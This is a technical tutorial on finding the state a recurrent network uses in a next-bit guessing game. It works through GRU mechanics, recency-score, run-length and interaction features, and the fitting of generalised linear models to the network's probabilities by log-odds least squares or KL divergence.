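# Distilling recurrent neural networks into history-feature models to find the state they use

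## Recurrent networks, hidden states and the history they summarise

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time. After each item it updates a vector of numbers called the hidden state, which is its only memory of earlier items. Researchers use these networks when the right output depends on what came before, as in translating a sentence, steering a machine that has only intermittent sensor readings, or modelling how a person guesses the next outcome in a game. The hidden state is hard to interpret because its numbers are unlabelled and two networks that behave identically can represent the same history with quite different numbers.

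One way round this is to study the network's behaviour instead of the vector. A researcher chooses a few plain summaries of the past, such as how recently each short pattern occurred or how long the current run is, and fits a simple model, called a history-feature model, to reproduce the network's outputs from them. If a small set of summaries reproduces the outputs and a smaller set does not, that is evidence about the state the network has learned. The strength of this evidence depends on what "state" means.

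### The task: guess the next bit

In *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem*, Godara, Callaway and Mattar (2026) had people play a coin game of 50 guesses, in which they predicted each item in a binary sequence before it appeared. They trained recurrent networks on these guesses.

Their source is a hidden Markov model (HMM), a process whose unseen state changes at random and emits each observation with a probability that depends on that state. This one has two states, so four numbers describe it: the chance $p_1$ of leaving state 1, the chance $p_2$ of leaving state 2, and the chances $r_1$ and $r_2$ of emitting a 1 in each. Small changes to these numbers make very different games. If the source nearly always switches, and emits 1 in one state and 0 in the other, the bits alternate. If it seldom switches, they come in long runs of mostly 1s or mostly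 0s. If $r_1 = r_2$, the state doesn't affect the bits and the source is equivalent to a biased coin.

The history is all the observations, actions and outcomes the network has received so far, in order. In the bit game, these are the earlier guesses and bits. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action for each history, which here is a single number, the probability of guessing 1.

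### How the network turns a history into a vector

At each step the network combines the old hidden state with the new input:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

In the bit game $x_t$ holds the previous guess and the previous bit. The network then reads its policy from the new vector. It takes a weighted sum of the entries of $h_t$, adds a constant, and passes the result through the logistic function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, which turns any number into a probability:

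$$\pi(a_t = 1 \mid \text{history}) = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

The simplest choice of $f$ recomputes the whole vector at every step, which makes it hard to train a network to retain information for long. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) introduced the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which has gates that control how much of the old hidden state it keeps. Godara and colleagues used a GRU with seven hidden units.

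Each unit of a GRU has two gates, and each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and the old hidden state. The reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into a proposed new value. When it is near 0, the unit behaves as if the current input were the first of the sequence. The update gate, $z$, then mixes the proposed value with the old one. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) gives the new value of a unit as $(1-z)$ times its old value plus $z$ times the proposed one, so a $z$ near 0 leaves the old value almost unchanged. (The paper that introduced the GRU swaps $z$ and $1-z$.) Because every unit has its own gates, some units can track the last step or two while others hold a value over many steps.

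Cho and colleagues compare the GRU to a leaky integrator, a running total that decays at a constant rate, except that the GRU can change the rate at each step. If $z$ were constant and the proposal depended only on the current input, the GRU would hold a weighted average of past inputs, with the most weight on recent ones. The recency scores of a history-feature model are similar averages, so a GRU's memory could plausibly resemble them.

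The update is deterministic, so the hidden state is a function of the history. After three steps, for example, $h_3 = f(f(f(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3)$, and the same pattern holds at any length. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) point out in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* that if two histories lead to the same vector, any later inputs will also take both to the same vectors, so the network can no longer distinguish them.

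The converse fails, because histories that lead to the same policy can still have different hidden states. By the last guess of the bit game there are $2^{49}$ possible strings of earlier bits, more than 500 trillion, and a network could in principle hold a slightly different vector for each of them while its policy made only a handful of distinctions. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) demonstrates the same freedom in a simpler network, with two linear layers and no recurrence, by choosing weights that arrange the hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant without changing the function the network computes.

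### When two histories count as one state

The geometry of the hidden vectors is therefore a poor guide to how many states a network has. The network's behaviour is a better guide. Two histories lead to the same state if the network gives the same outputs after both, whatever inputs follow.

A policy that always guesses a repeat of the last bit will guess 1 after both 0001 and 1101. If the same bits then follow both histories, its later guesses will also match. The policy needs only one bit of memory, to store the last bit, whether the network that implements it has seven hidden units or seven hundred.

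A sufficient state is a summary of the history that determines the policy, so histories with the same summary get the same action probabilities. For the repeating policy, the full history, the last two bits and the last bit alone are all sufficient states. The minimal state, here the last bit, is the coarsest sufficient state, which keeps only the distinctions that affect the action probabilities. *Computational Mechanics*, a paper on the theory of prediction, identifies a minimal summary as one that can be computed from any other sufficient summary by discarding distinctions.

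Two histories count as the same state only if the policy would act the same way after both at every later step, given the same inputs. Suppose a policy guesses whichever bit came two places back. It guesses 0 after both 00 and 01. If the next bit is 0, the histories become 000 and 010, and the guesses are 0 and 1. The policy therefore has to keep the last two bits, which makes four states, but a test that looked only at the next guess would find two. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) builds this requirement into its definition, which puts two histories in the same class only if the agent's future actions have the same probabilities under every possible sequence of future observations.

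A network's state can be small and still depend on the whole input history. In the parity task, a network outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. One bit of state is enough, but it depends on every symbol since the start, so the last few symbols can't determine it. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a 100-unit network on all parity sequences up to length ten and then listed the distinct states it had learned. They found far more than two, but exactly two remained after they merged the states that always led to the same outputs.

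### Required, contained and used

In the parity network, the information the task needs differs from the information in the hidden state. People who study recurrent networks often conflate the two, and which information the policy uses is a separate question.

In the bit game, when the player knows the four numbers of the source, the standard answer to what the task requires is the belief state, which is the probability of each unseen state given the history. With two states, this is a single number. Suppose the source leaves either state one time in ten, emits a 1 nine times in ten in state 1, and emits a 1 one time in ten in state 2. A player who starts with no idea of the state and sees a 1 should put the chance that the source is now in state 1 at 0.82, and the chance that the next bit is a 1 at about 0.76. A second 1 would raise these to 0.88 and 0.80, while a 0 would lower them to 0.37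 and 0.40. Each update needs only the previous belief and the new bit, so the player can forget the earlier bits. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, stress that this parallels the recurrence above, since both take an old summary and a new input and return a new summary.

The people in the coin game did not know the four numbers. An ideal player in their position has to work out the kind of source while tracking its state, which takes more memory than storing one probability.

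A hidden state contains whatever information could be recovered from it, which can be a great deal even if the recurrent weights are never trained. *Towards a Comprehensive Theory of Reservoir Computing* (2025) describes reservoir computing, in which engineers leave the recurrent weights random and fixed and fit only the readout. The design relies on the random network still storing past inputs. A readout that only repeats the last input bit would ignore nearly all of this stored information.

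Training seems to bring the contents of the hidden state closer to what the task requires. Lambrechts and colleagues measured how much information recurrent networks' hidden states carried about the belief state as the networks learned to act for reward in mazes and on simulated hills. During training, information about the variables that mattered for acting well increased, and information about irrelevant ones decreased. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained recurrent networks and transformers to predict the next symbol, and found that a weighted sum of each network's activations plus a constant closely approximated the belief state. The same fit was poor for networks with random weights.

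These findings concern what the hidden state contains, but the network may not use all of it. Researchers usually study the contents with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a probe may succeed by using information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in vision transformers that count objects. In the last layer, probes could predict the count from the parts of the representation that stood for the objects, yet swapping in values from another image did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little, but the swap did change the answer.

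The policy uses its minimal state, which consists of the distinctions between histories that affect what the network does, now or later. This state can be smaller than the task requires, since the network may not play well. It can also be larger. For example, if the source is a coin of known bias, past flips don't help predict the next one, but a network trained on human guesses may still use the last outcome because people do.

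In an example from Baltieri and colleagues, a device holds a hidden bit. One action replaces the bit with a fair coin flip, the other leaves it alone, and the agent gets a noisy reading after each action. Predicting the readings under every possible course of action takes infinitely many states, because each further "leave it alone" brings new evidence and a new belief. The agent in the example resets the bit, leaves it alone once or twice, and resets again. Three memory states are enough to run this agent, so an observer would be wrong to assume that it tracks the full belief.

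### The tools

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive symbols, called a unigram, bigram or trigram when n is 1, 2 or 3. The strings 010101 and 000111 each contain three 0s and three 1s, so a player who only counts unigrams cannot tell them apart. Their bigrams differ, because 00 and 11 each occur twice in the second string and never in the first. A recency score is an exponentially weighted record of how often and how recently an n-gram has occurred. Run length is the number of times in a row the latest symbol has occurred.

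A generalised linear model (GLM) passes a weighted sum of features through a fixed function, here the logistic function, to give a probability. The last step of the GRU above has this form, with the hidden units as the features. A history-feature model keeps that last step but replaces the hidden units with summaries of the history that a person specified and can name.

Distillation means training a simpler model to reproduce the outputs of a trained network. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2006 that fitted a small model to the predictions of a large ensemble, mainly to save computation. The simpler model learns from the network's probabilities, which contain more information than its choices alone. For example, the network can guess 1 whether it gives 1 a probability of 0.55 or 0.95. In a speech-recognition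 experiment in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), a model trained on 3% of the data with ordinary labels got 44.5% of test frames right. It got 57.0% right when its targets were the probabilities of a fully trained model, and a model trained on all the data got 58.9%.

The distilled model here is meant to be readable, so we judge it by its fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs match the network's, and not by how well either model does the task. A distilled model that predicted the bits better than the network would be a worse copy because its outputs would differ from the network's.

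A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that moves between them according to each input symbol. Here, each state also has an output. The policy that repeats the last bit is an automaton with two states, "last bit was 0" and "last bit was 1", and each incoming bit moves the machine to the matching state.

There are two strategies for finding the state a network uses. The first is to propose summaries of the past, use a GLM to predict the policy from them, and find how few are needed to predict it well. The second is to sort the network's hidden vectors into discrete states, record which state follows each state on each symbol, and check whether the resulting automaton gives the same outputs as the network.

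## Turning a history into features: n-grams, run length and recent outcomes

The first strategy starts from a list of candidate summaries, which limits what a researcher can find. Godara and colleagues used recency scores for n-grams, run length, recent outcomes, and interactions (products of other features). Each takes a line of arithmetic to update when a new bit arrives.

### Recency scores

Each n-gram $g$ has its own score $Q_g$. After every bit, the score moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards 1 if the last $n$ bits spell $g$, and the same fraction of the way towards 0 if they don't:

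$$Q_g \leftarrow Q_g + \alpha\,(\mathbf{1}[g \text{ just occurred}] - Q_g)$$

Godara and colleagues describe "exponentially weighted recency scores for the occurrence of *n*-grams" but don't write out the update rule. The rule given here is the simplest one that fits their description. They call the scores Q-values, a term from reinforcement learning (learning from reward), where the same rule tracks how much reward an action has brought.

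Each step multiplies the old score by $1-\alpha$ and adds $\alpha$ if $g$ has just occurred. Starting from 0, the score after $t$ steps is therefore

$$Q_g(t) = \alpha \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} (1-\alpha)^k \,\mathbf{1}[g \text{ occurred } k \text{ steps ago}]$$

A lag regression is a GLM with a separate input and weight for each past bit, counting back from the latest. The formula shows that a recency score is a lag regression whose weights fall geometrically, by a factor of $1-\alpha$ per step. If a GLM gives $Q_g$ the weight $w$, the implied lag weights are $w\alpha$, $w\alpha(1-\alpha)$, $w\alpha(1-\alpha)^2$ and so on. By the last guess of the bit game, the two numbers $w$ and $\alpha$ replace 49 separate lag weights, but the model can't fit weights that follow any other pattern.

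With $\alpha = 0.3$, an occurrence loses half its weight in about two steps. People may forget much more slowly. In *Human Inferences about Sequences*, Meyniel, Maheu and Dehaene (2016) fitted decaying counts to brain responses to tones and found a half-life of about 11 tones, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.06.

Unigram scores can represent frequency matching, the habit of guessing 1 about as often as 1s have recently appeared. A GLM with a weight of 4 on $Q_1$ and a constant of −2 approximates this habit. When $Q_1$ is 0.7, the GLM guesses 1 with probability 0.69.

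A recency score contains more information than a GLM can extract from it. *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade, 2025) studies the same average, which it calls a "memory trace", and proves that if $\alpha$ is a fraction strictly between 0 and 1, any two different finite histories produce different traces. The scores for 0 and 1 together therefore determine the whole sequence of bits.

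However, reading an old bit from the unigram scores takes a very steep function. Eberhard and colleagues also showed that two histories with the same last $m$ symbols leave traces at most $\sqrt{2}(1-\alpha)^m$ apart, which is 0.04 for ten shared symbols and $\alpha = 0.3$. A GLM's weighted sum can't isolate a bit from before those ten. So when a GLM on unigram scores fits badly, the scores may still contain the missing information in a form the GLM can't use.

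### What occurred and what comes next

A bigram score records how often, say, 01 has occurred lately. A player who wants to guess the next bit needs something slightly different, namely how often a 1 has followed a 0. The conditional version of the score estimates this. For a context $c$, it changes only when the bits just before the new bit $o_t$ were $c$:

$$P_{1|c} \leftarrow P_{1|c} + \alpha\,(o_t - P_{1|c}) \quad \text{if } c \text{ came just before } o_t$$

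At all other times it keeps its value.

The score for 01 can be low because 0s are rare or because a 0 is usually followed by another 0, and the conditional score separates these cases. The score for 01 also decays at every step without a 01, while the conditional score updates only after a 0. Suppose a sequence alternates for a while and then settles on 1. Ten steps after the last 01, with $\alpha = 0.3$, the score for 01 has fallen to 3% of its former value, so a GLM using it has almost no information about what used to follow a 0. The conditional score for "1 after 0" hasn't changed, because there have been no more 0s.

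In the conditional version, the weight of an old observation depends on how many times its context has come up since, so a regression with fixed lag weights cannot reproduce it. The ratio of occurrence scores $Q_{01}/(Q_{00}+Q_{01})$ approximates the conditional version, but a GLM given those scores cannot form the ratio because it only adds its weighted features.

Meyniel and colleagues used such a ratio in a model that keeps a decaying count of each transition, adds one to every count and divides. They compared it with models that track only how common each item is, or only how often the sequence alternates. The data were brain responses, which grow when a tone is surprising, recorded in a 1976 experiment while people listened to random series of two tones. Item frequency could not account for the weak response when a tone continued an alternating pattern, and alternation frequency could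 not account for the effect of one tone being more common overall. Transition probabilities accounted for both with the same single free parameter, and fit the data clearly better on a measure that penalises extra parameters.

The 1976 experimenters had proposed a model closer to a history-feature model, a weighted sum of a tone's overall frequency, its recent frequency and a score for alternation. It fitted about as well as transition probabilities but had more parameters. So people may well use transition probabilities, and a network trained on their guesses could use them too, even if a GLM on occurrence scores fits the network quite well.

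### Run length, recent outcomes and interactions

Run length $L$ goes up by one when the new bit equals the last one, and resets to 1 when it differs:

$$L \leftarrow \begin{cases} \min(L+1,\, L_{\max}) & \text{if } o_t = o_{t-1} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The cap $L_{\max}$ keeps a few very long runs from dominating the fit. It is also realistic for some animals. In Hermoso-Mendizabal, Hyafil and colleagues (2020), *Response outcomes gate the impact of expectations on perceptual decisions*, rats' tendency to repeat or alternate grew with the number of consecutive correct repetitions or alternations and levelled off after 5 to 10.

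The features need to include run length to capture streak effects, such as the gambler's belief that a 0 is due after four 1s. Recency scores are a poor substitute because a break in the streak doesn't reset them. For example, with $\alpha = 0.3$, the history 1111101 ends in a run of one and 0000111 ends in a run of three, but $Q_1$ is higher after the first (0.71 against 0.66). A policy that reacts to the current streak has to rank these histories in the opposite order. The GLM also needs a sign on the run length, plus for 1s and minus for 0s, because the two kinds of run should push the guess in opposite directions.

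Lagged outcome terms are the last few bits themselves, each with its own weight, so the model can rely on a bit at one specific position. For example, a single lag-two term can express the policy from the previous section that guesses whichever bit came two places back, which a recency score can't do because it always gives the latest bit more weight than the one before.

Lagged terms can also represent win-stay lose-shift, the rule of repeating a guess that was right and switching after one that was wrong. In the bit game this is the same as copying the last bit, since a player who guesses 1 and sees a 0 switches to 0. If a player stays after a win more reliably than they shift after a loss, the model needs the last guess as an additional input. In tasks with two levers that sometimes give a reward, the outcome doesn't show whether the other lever would have given one, so the model needs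 the product of the last choice and its reward.

A fixed habit of alternating requires only a negative weight on the last outcome, but a player who alternates when the sequence has been alternating requires an interaction term. Let $Q_{\text{alt}} = Q_{01} + Q_{10}$ be the alternation score. When it is high, this player should guess 0 after a 1 and 1 after a 0. $Q_{\text{alt}}$ alone shifts the predicted guess in the same direction whatever the last bit was. The product of $Q_{\text{alt}}$ and the last bit, coded as +1 or −1, shifts it in the right direction in both cases when given a negative weight.

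Similarly, multiplying run length by a bigram score lets the effect of a streak depend on how streaky the sequence has been. After four 1s in a row, the model can predict a fifth if repetitions have been common and a change if they have been rare.

### A history worked by hand

Suppose the source emits 1, 1, 0, 1. The table gives the features after each bit. We set $\alpha = 0.3$ and start occurrence scores at 0 and conditional scores at 0.5.

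| Feature | after 1 | after 1, 1 | after 1, 1, 0 | after 1, 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q_1$ | 0.300 | 0.510 | 0.357 | 0.550 |
| $Q_0$ | 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.210 |
| $Q_{11}$ | 0 | 0.300 | 0.210 | 0.147 |
| $Q_{10}$ | 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.210 |
| $Q_{01}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.300 |
| $Q_{00}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $P_{1\mid 1}$ | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| $P_{1\mid 0}$ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.650 |
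| Run length | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Last outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Outcome before that | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Run length × $Q_{11}$ | 0 | 0.600 | 0.210 | 0.147 |

For example, the last bit raises $Q_1$ from 0.357 to $0.357 + 0.3 \times (1 - 0.357) = 0.550$. $P_{1|1}$ doesn't change on that bit because the bit before it was a 0.

The features give different predictions for the fifth bit. The unigram scores favour 1, which has been more common. The last bit was a 1, and 10 has a higher score than 11, so a player who follows bigrams would lean towards 0. The conditional score also favours 0, since it puts the chance of another 1 at 0.455. Researchers need histories like this one, where the features give different predictions, to tell which feature a network uses.

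### How many features, and how many are redundant

There are $2^n$ binary n-grams of length $n$, so a model has 2 unigram, 4 bigram or 8 trigram scores, or 14 scores if it includes all three lengths. If each symbol pairs a guess with a bit, as in the network's input in the bit game, there are four symbols and the counts become 4, 16 and 64. The number of pairwise products also grows quickly. Four bigram scores, run length and two lagged outcomes make seven features, which have 21 possible pairs.

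Many of these features are redundant. Exactly one unigram occurs at each step, so $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ add up to a total that depends only on the number of symbols $t$, which Eberhard and colleagues give as $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. In the table, $0.550 + 0.210 = 0.760 = 1 - 0.7^4$. Once the total is near 1, each score determines the other, so a GLM with both scores and a constant can make the same predictions with different weights. Early in the game the total is still rising, and the model can use it to treat the first few guesses differently. Starting both unigram scores at 0.5 and each bigram score at 0.25 prevents this by keeping each total at 1 from the start.

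Bigram scores contain the unigram scores. Every 1 after the first bit completes either a 11 or a 01, so $Q_{11} + Q_{01}$ equals $Q_1$, apart from a fading contribution from the very first bit. Likewise $Q_{11} + Q_{10}$ equals the value $Q_1$ had one step earlier. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$Q_{01} - Q_{10} = \alpha\,(o_t - Q_1(t-1))$$

If $\alpha$ is small, the scores for 01 and 10 are nearly equal, because a sequence can't go from 0 to 1 twice without going back in between. This makes it hard to estimate separate weights for them in a GLM. The last outcome $o_t$ is also a weighted sum of bigram scores, because $Q_1(t-1)$ is a sum of them.

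If all the scores share one $\alpha$, the four bigram scores carry the same information for a GLM as three features: $Q_1$, the last outcome and the alternation score. Before interactions, moving to bigrams therefore adds only the alternation score to a unigram model that already includes the last outcome. This score records how often the sequence has recently alternated. The eight trigram scores contain the bigram scores and the last two outcomes in the same way. Of the 14 scores up to length three, at most seven are independent once the model has a constant.

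Redundant features don't change the predictions, but they make individual weights meaningless. The same problem arises in behavioural research. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* describes a lag regression for mice that press one of two levers. Each past trial enters the regression as three inputs: rewarded choice, unrewarded choice, and choice regardless of reward. Each input is +1 for right, −1 for left and 0 if it doesn't apply. The paper notes that these inputs are not strictly orthogonal; the third is exactly the sum of the first two.

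*Exponential history integration with diverse temporal scales in retrosplenial cortex* used only rewarded choices and unrewarded choices, while *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons* (2026) used rewarded choices and all choices regardless of reward. These sets can express the same policies, but the weight on a rewarded choice measures the whole effect of that choice in the first set and only the extra effect of the reward in the second.

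### Fast and slow traces of past choices

Lag regressions like these fit the shape of the weights to the data, whereas reinforcement-learning models assume a decaying shape and update a few running values. *Choice history effects in mice and humans improve reward harvesting efficiency* (López-Yépez, Martin and colleagues, 2021) showed when the two kinds of model are equivalent.

In the experiment, 11 mice and 19 people repeatedly chose between two options. Once a reward became available at an option, it stayed there until the player chose that option, so the longer an option went unchosen, the more likely it was to hold a reward. A good player should therefore sometimes switch away from the better option, and the best time to switch depends on the player's own past choices.

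Their model adds two choice traces to the usual running estimate of reward. Each trace is a recency score for choosing left, one with a fast learning rate $\tau_F$ and one with a slow rate $\tau_S$. With weights $\varphi$ and $\vartheta$ on the traces, unrolling them as above gives a choice made $m$ trials ago a weight proportional to

$$b_m = \varphi\,\tau_F(1-\tau_F)^{m-1} + \vartheta\,\tau_S(1-\tau_S)^{m-1}$$

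Combining two traces with opposite signs allows the weights on past choices to change sign as the choices get older, whereas the weights from a single trace can only fade. For instance, with $\varphi = -1$, $\tau_F = 0.6$, $\vartheta = 2$ and $\tau_S = 0.1$, the first five weights are −0.40, −0.06, 0.07, 0.11 and 0.12, so the player tends to switch away from what they chose in the last two trials and return to what they chose before that. López-Yépez and colleagues needed this flexibility to reproduce the wavy pattern in the animals' choices.

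The equivalence holds only if there are enough trials for the starting values to fade, the regression reaches far enough back, and the reward estimate decays for an option that the player does not choose. Earlier work had proved the reward half of the result for a version of the model with this decay. Standard reinforcement-learning models update only the chosen option, so their reward estimate is another case of the conditional score, with the choice as the context, and has no fixed lag weights.

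The converse is weaker, because a free lag regression can take shapes that two traces can't. López-Yépez and colleagues simulated a player who knew the exact reward probabilities. When these were 0.1 and 0.4, the player chose the poorer option every fifth trial, and the regression had a sharp peak at a lag of five. A sum of two decaying curves would blur that peak. If a network had learned such a periodic rule, a few lagged terms would reveal it but recency scores would not.

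### When the last outcome switches a feature off

The rats in Hermoso-Mendizabal and colleagues' experiment heard a mixture of two tones and reported which was louder. The correct side repeated with probability 0.7 in some blocks of trials and 0.2 in others, so rats could do better by tracking repetitions. The researchers fitted a GLM to each rat's choices with two kinds of history feature from the last ten trials, both split by outcome: the side of each response, and whether each response repeated or reversed the one before.

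Only transitions between two correct responses had much effect on later choices. When the researchers refitted the GLM to trials that came just after an error, the weights on those transitions vanished as well. After one mistake, every rat behaved as if it did not know how often the correct side had been repeating.

The information was still there, however. The strength of a rat's bias before an error predicted its bias after the next correct response, in all ten rats. The error had suppressed the effect of the tally without erasing it. As a feature, this is a product of three terms:

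$$\text{transition bias} = c_t \times z_t \times r_{t-1}$$

Here $z_t$ is a running score for repetitions minus alternations, $r_{t-1}$ is the last response (+1 for right, −1 for left), and $c_t$ is a gate that is near 1 after a correct response and near 0 after an error. Multiplying by the last response converts "repeat" into left or right, as in the alternation feature for the bit game. A fitted model that could learn its own gate recovered the pattern in seven of the ten rats.

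Just after an error, a history full of repetitions and a history full of alternations have the same effect on the rat's next choice, apart from the effects of the individual responses. They still count as different states because the rat's choices after the next success differ. A researcher who looked only at choices after errors would wrongly conclude that the rat keeps no tally of repetitions and alternations.

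Leaving out a feature can also distort the weights on the remaining features. When Hermoso-Mendizabal and colleagues dropped the transition terms, the weights on past responses no longer changed steadily with lag. Someone who saw only that model might have tried to explain a pattern caused by the omission.

### Hand-made and learned summaries

Researchers can choose history features by hand or let an algorithm learn a summary of the history. Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, using each to predict doctors' decisions in four areas of medicine. The hand-made summaries combined the patient's current measurements, the last treatment, running totals over the whole record and a short window of recent visits.

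In sepsis, a few such features closed most of the gap between a logistic regression on current measurements alone and a recurrent network with the full history. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the regression scored 82.1 and the network scored 95.7. Adding the last treatment raised the regression's score to 91.3, and adding running totals and two more past steps raised it to 92.3.

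However, the averages made simple summaries look better than they were. The last treatment alone scored 88.0 in sepsis because doctors often continue the same treatment, but it predicted poorly early in treatment. Compared with the best readable model that learned its own summary, it did about 7% worse for patients in steadier condition and 9% to 11% worse for those whose condition was changing fastest. A policy that mostly repeats the same action is easy to fit on average, but the features that matter for its state show up when it changes action.

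Summaries learned from data can match features a researcher would build by hand. Nicoletti and Celani (2026), in *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, fitted machines with a few discrete states to sequences of observations and actions, without specifying any features. In one test, a simulated cell decided whether to keep swimming by comparing its last two chemical readings. The best machine had four states, one for each combination of those readings, which is what a researcher would have built from two lagged terms and their product. Some of the machines they fitted to other behaviour corresponded to exponentially smoothed counts, a coarse version of a recency score.

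The learned approach doesn't depend on the researcher thinking of the right feature. In another test, a simulated agent acted on whether the sum of the digits it had seen was odd or even. Few people would have thought to list that feature, but a three-state machine reproduced it exactly. The learned approach needs more data, though, because the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of states, and researchers still have to work out what each state represents. A recency score varies continuously, so approximating it well also takes many discrete states, while a history-feature model needs only one number and a value for $\alpha$.

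## Fitting a generalised linear model to the network's policy

Fitting a history-feature model is ordinary regression, except that the data come from a network. This has two advantages over regression on data from people or animals. A researcher can easily run the network on any history, and the same history always gives the same probability.

### The procedure

The network has finished training, and its weights stay fixed throughout.

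1. Choose a set of sequences. Each guess in a sequence has its own history, so a 50-guess game supplies 50 of them.
2. Run the network through each sequence and record the probability of guessing 1 at every step.
3. Compute the features at each step from the bits and guesses the network had received by then.
4. Divide the sequences into a training set, a validation set and a test set, keeping each sequence whole.
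5. For each feature set, fit the GLM's weights on the training set. Use the validation set to choose $\alpha$ and any penalty on large weights.
6. Score each fitted model on the test set.
7. Compare nested feature sets, in which each set contains the one before it: unigrams, then bigrams as well, then trigrams as well.

The smallest set that scores about as well as the larger ones is the candidate for the network's state.

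Step 3 is easy to get wrong. If the features lag the network by one time step, the GLM's input will omit the latest bit, and every network will seem to need more features than it does.

### Why the target is a probability

Suppose the network guesses 1 with probability 0.7 after half of the histories and 0.3 after the other half. A copy that reproduced these probabilities exactly would explain only 16% of the variance in the network's sampled guesses, because the remaining variance comes from random sampling. The same copy would explain 100% of the variance in the probabilities, so any shortfall when they are the target is due to error in the copy.

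Sampled guesses can still appear in the histories, since the network receives its own last guess as an input. They add no noise to the target, because the recorded probability is the network's response to those guesses.

Some teachers supply only samples, so their action probabilities have to be estimated. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, did this for commercial language models by asking the same question repeatedly. They measured differences by total variation distance, which for two actions is the absolute difference between the two probabilities of guessing 1. For one model, two batches of 16 responses to the same input differed by 0.092 on average, whereas a frozen GRU's output probabilities would be identical each time.

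Another option is to train on the teacher's most probable action. *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (2023) lists a loss of this kind, the negative log-likelihood, as one of three in common use, along with squared error and KL divergence. This loss is a poor choice for reading a network's state because it ignores how confident the network was.

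If $\alpha$ and the penalty are well chosen but the GLM still falls short in matching the network's probabilities, either features are missing or the GLM combines them in the wrong way. Fitting a more flexible model, such as a small decision tree, to the same features can distinguish these cases. If the tree does much better, the features were adequate and the GLM's weighted sum was the wrong way to combine them. If the tree does no better, and histories with nearly equal features still get different probabilities, at least one feature is missing. The tree has to be small because recency scores encode the whole sequence in their later decimals, and a flexible enough model could use those decimals to identify each history and memorise its probabilities.

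### Two objectives and how they disagree

Write $p_i$ for the network's probability of guessing 1 after history $i$, $q_i$ for the GLM's probability, and $\phi_i$ for the features. One objective is least squares on the log-odds. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is the number a GRU computes just before it applies the logistic function. The fit minimises

$$\sum_i \left(\ell_i - \beta\cdot\phi_i - b\right)^2$$

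and its score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\ell_i - \hat\ell_i)^2}{\sum_i (\ell_i - \bar\ell)^2}$$

where $\hat\ell_i$ is the GLM's prediction and $\bar\ell$ is the average. This is linear regression, so the best weights have an exact formula.

The other objective is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities:

$$-\sum_i \left[\,p_i \log q_i + (1-p_i)\log(1-q_i)\,\right]$$

A perfect copy doesn't bring this to zero, because an uncertain network has some entropy of its own. Subtracting that entropy leaves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the copy is exact:

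$$\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q_i) = p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i} + (1-p_i)\log\frac{1-p_i}{1-q_i}$$

The entropy term does not depend on the copy. As *FunDM* (2026) notes for a small model trained on a frozen language model's probabilities, cross-entropy and KL divergence therefore have the same gradients when the teacher is fixed, and lead to the same fit. To put the result on a scale like that of $R^2$, researchers can use the deviance explained:

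$$D^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q_i)}{\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)}$$

where $\bar p$ is the network's average probability. A model that always predicts $\bar p$ scores 0, and an exact copy scores 1.

The objectives differ most when the network is nearly certain. If the network gives 0.99 and the copy gives 0.999, the error in probability is 0.009 and the KL divergence is 0.014, but the log-odds are off by 2.3. If the network gives 0.5, the same log-odds error means the copy gives 0.91, and the KL divergence is 0.56, 40 times as large. Least squares on the log-odds penalises the two errors equally.

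This can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose that after six histories the network's probabilities are 0.999, 0.99, 0.7, 0.3, 0.01 and 0.001. Model A matches these except that it never goes above 0.99 or below 0.01. Model B gives 0.5 in place of 0.7 and 0.3, and matches the other four.

| Score | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ on log-odds | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Deviance explained | 0.995 | 0.94 |
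| Average KL divergence | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| $R^2$ on probabilities | 0.9998 | 0.92 |

Copy B has the better $R^2$ on the log-odds, although it has lost every distinction the network makes when it is unsure. Copy A is better on the other three scores, but it has lost distinctions the network makes when it is nearly certain. For example, if the network gives 0.99 after a run of five and 0.999 after a run of eight, a copy that gives the same probability after both runs loses that distinction, but this increases its KL divergence only slightly.

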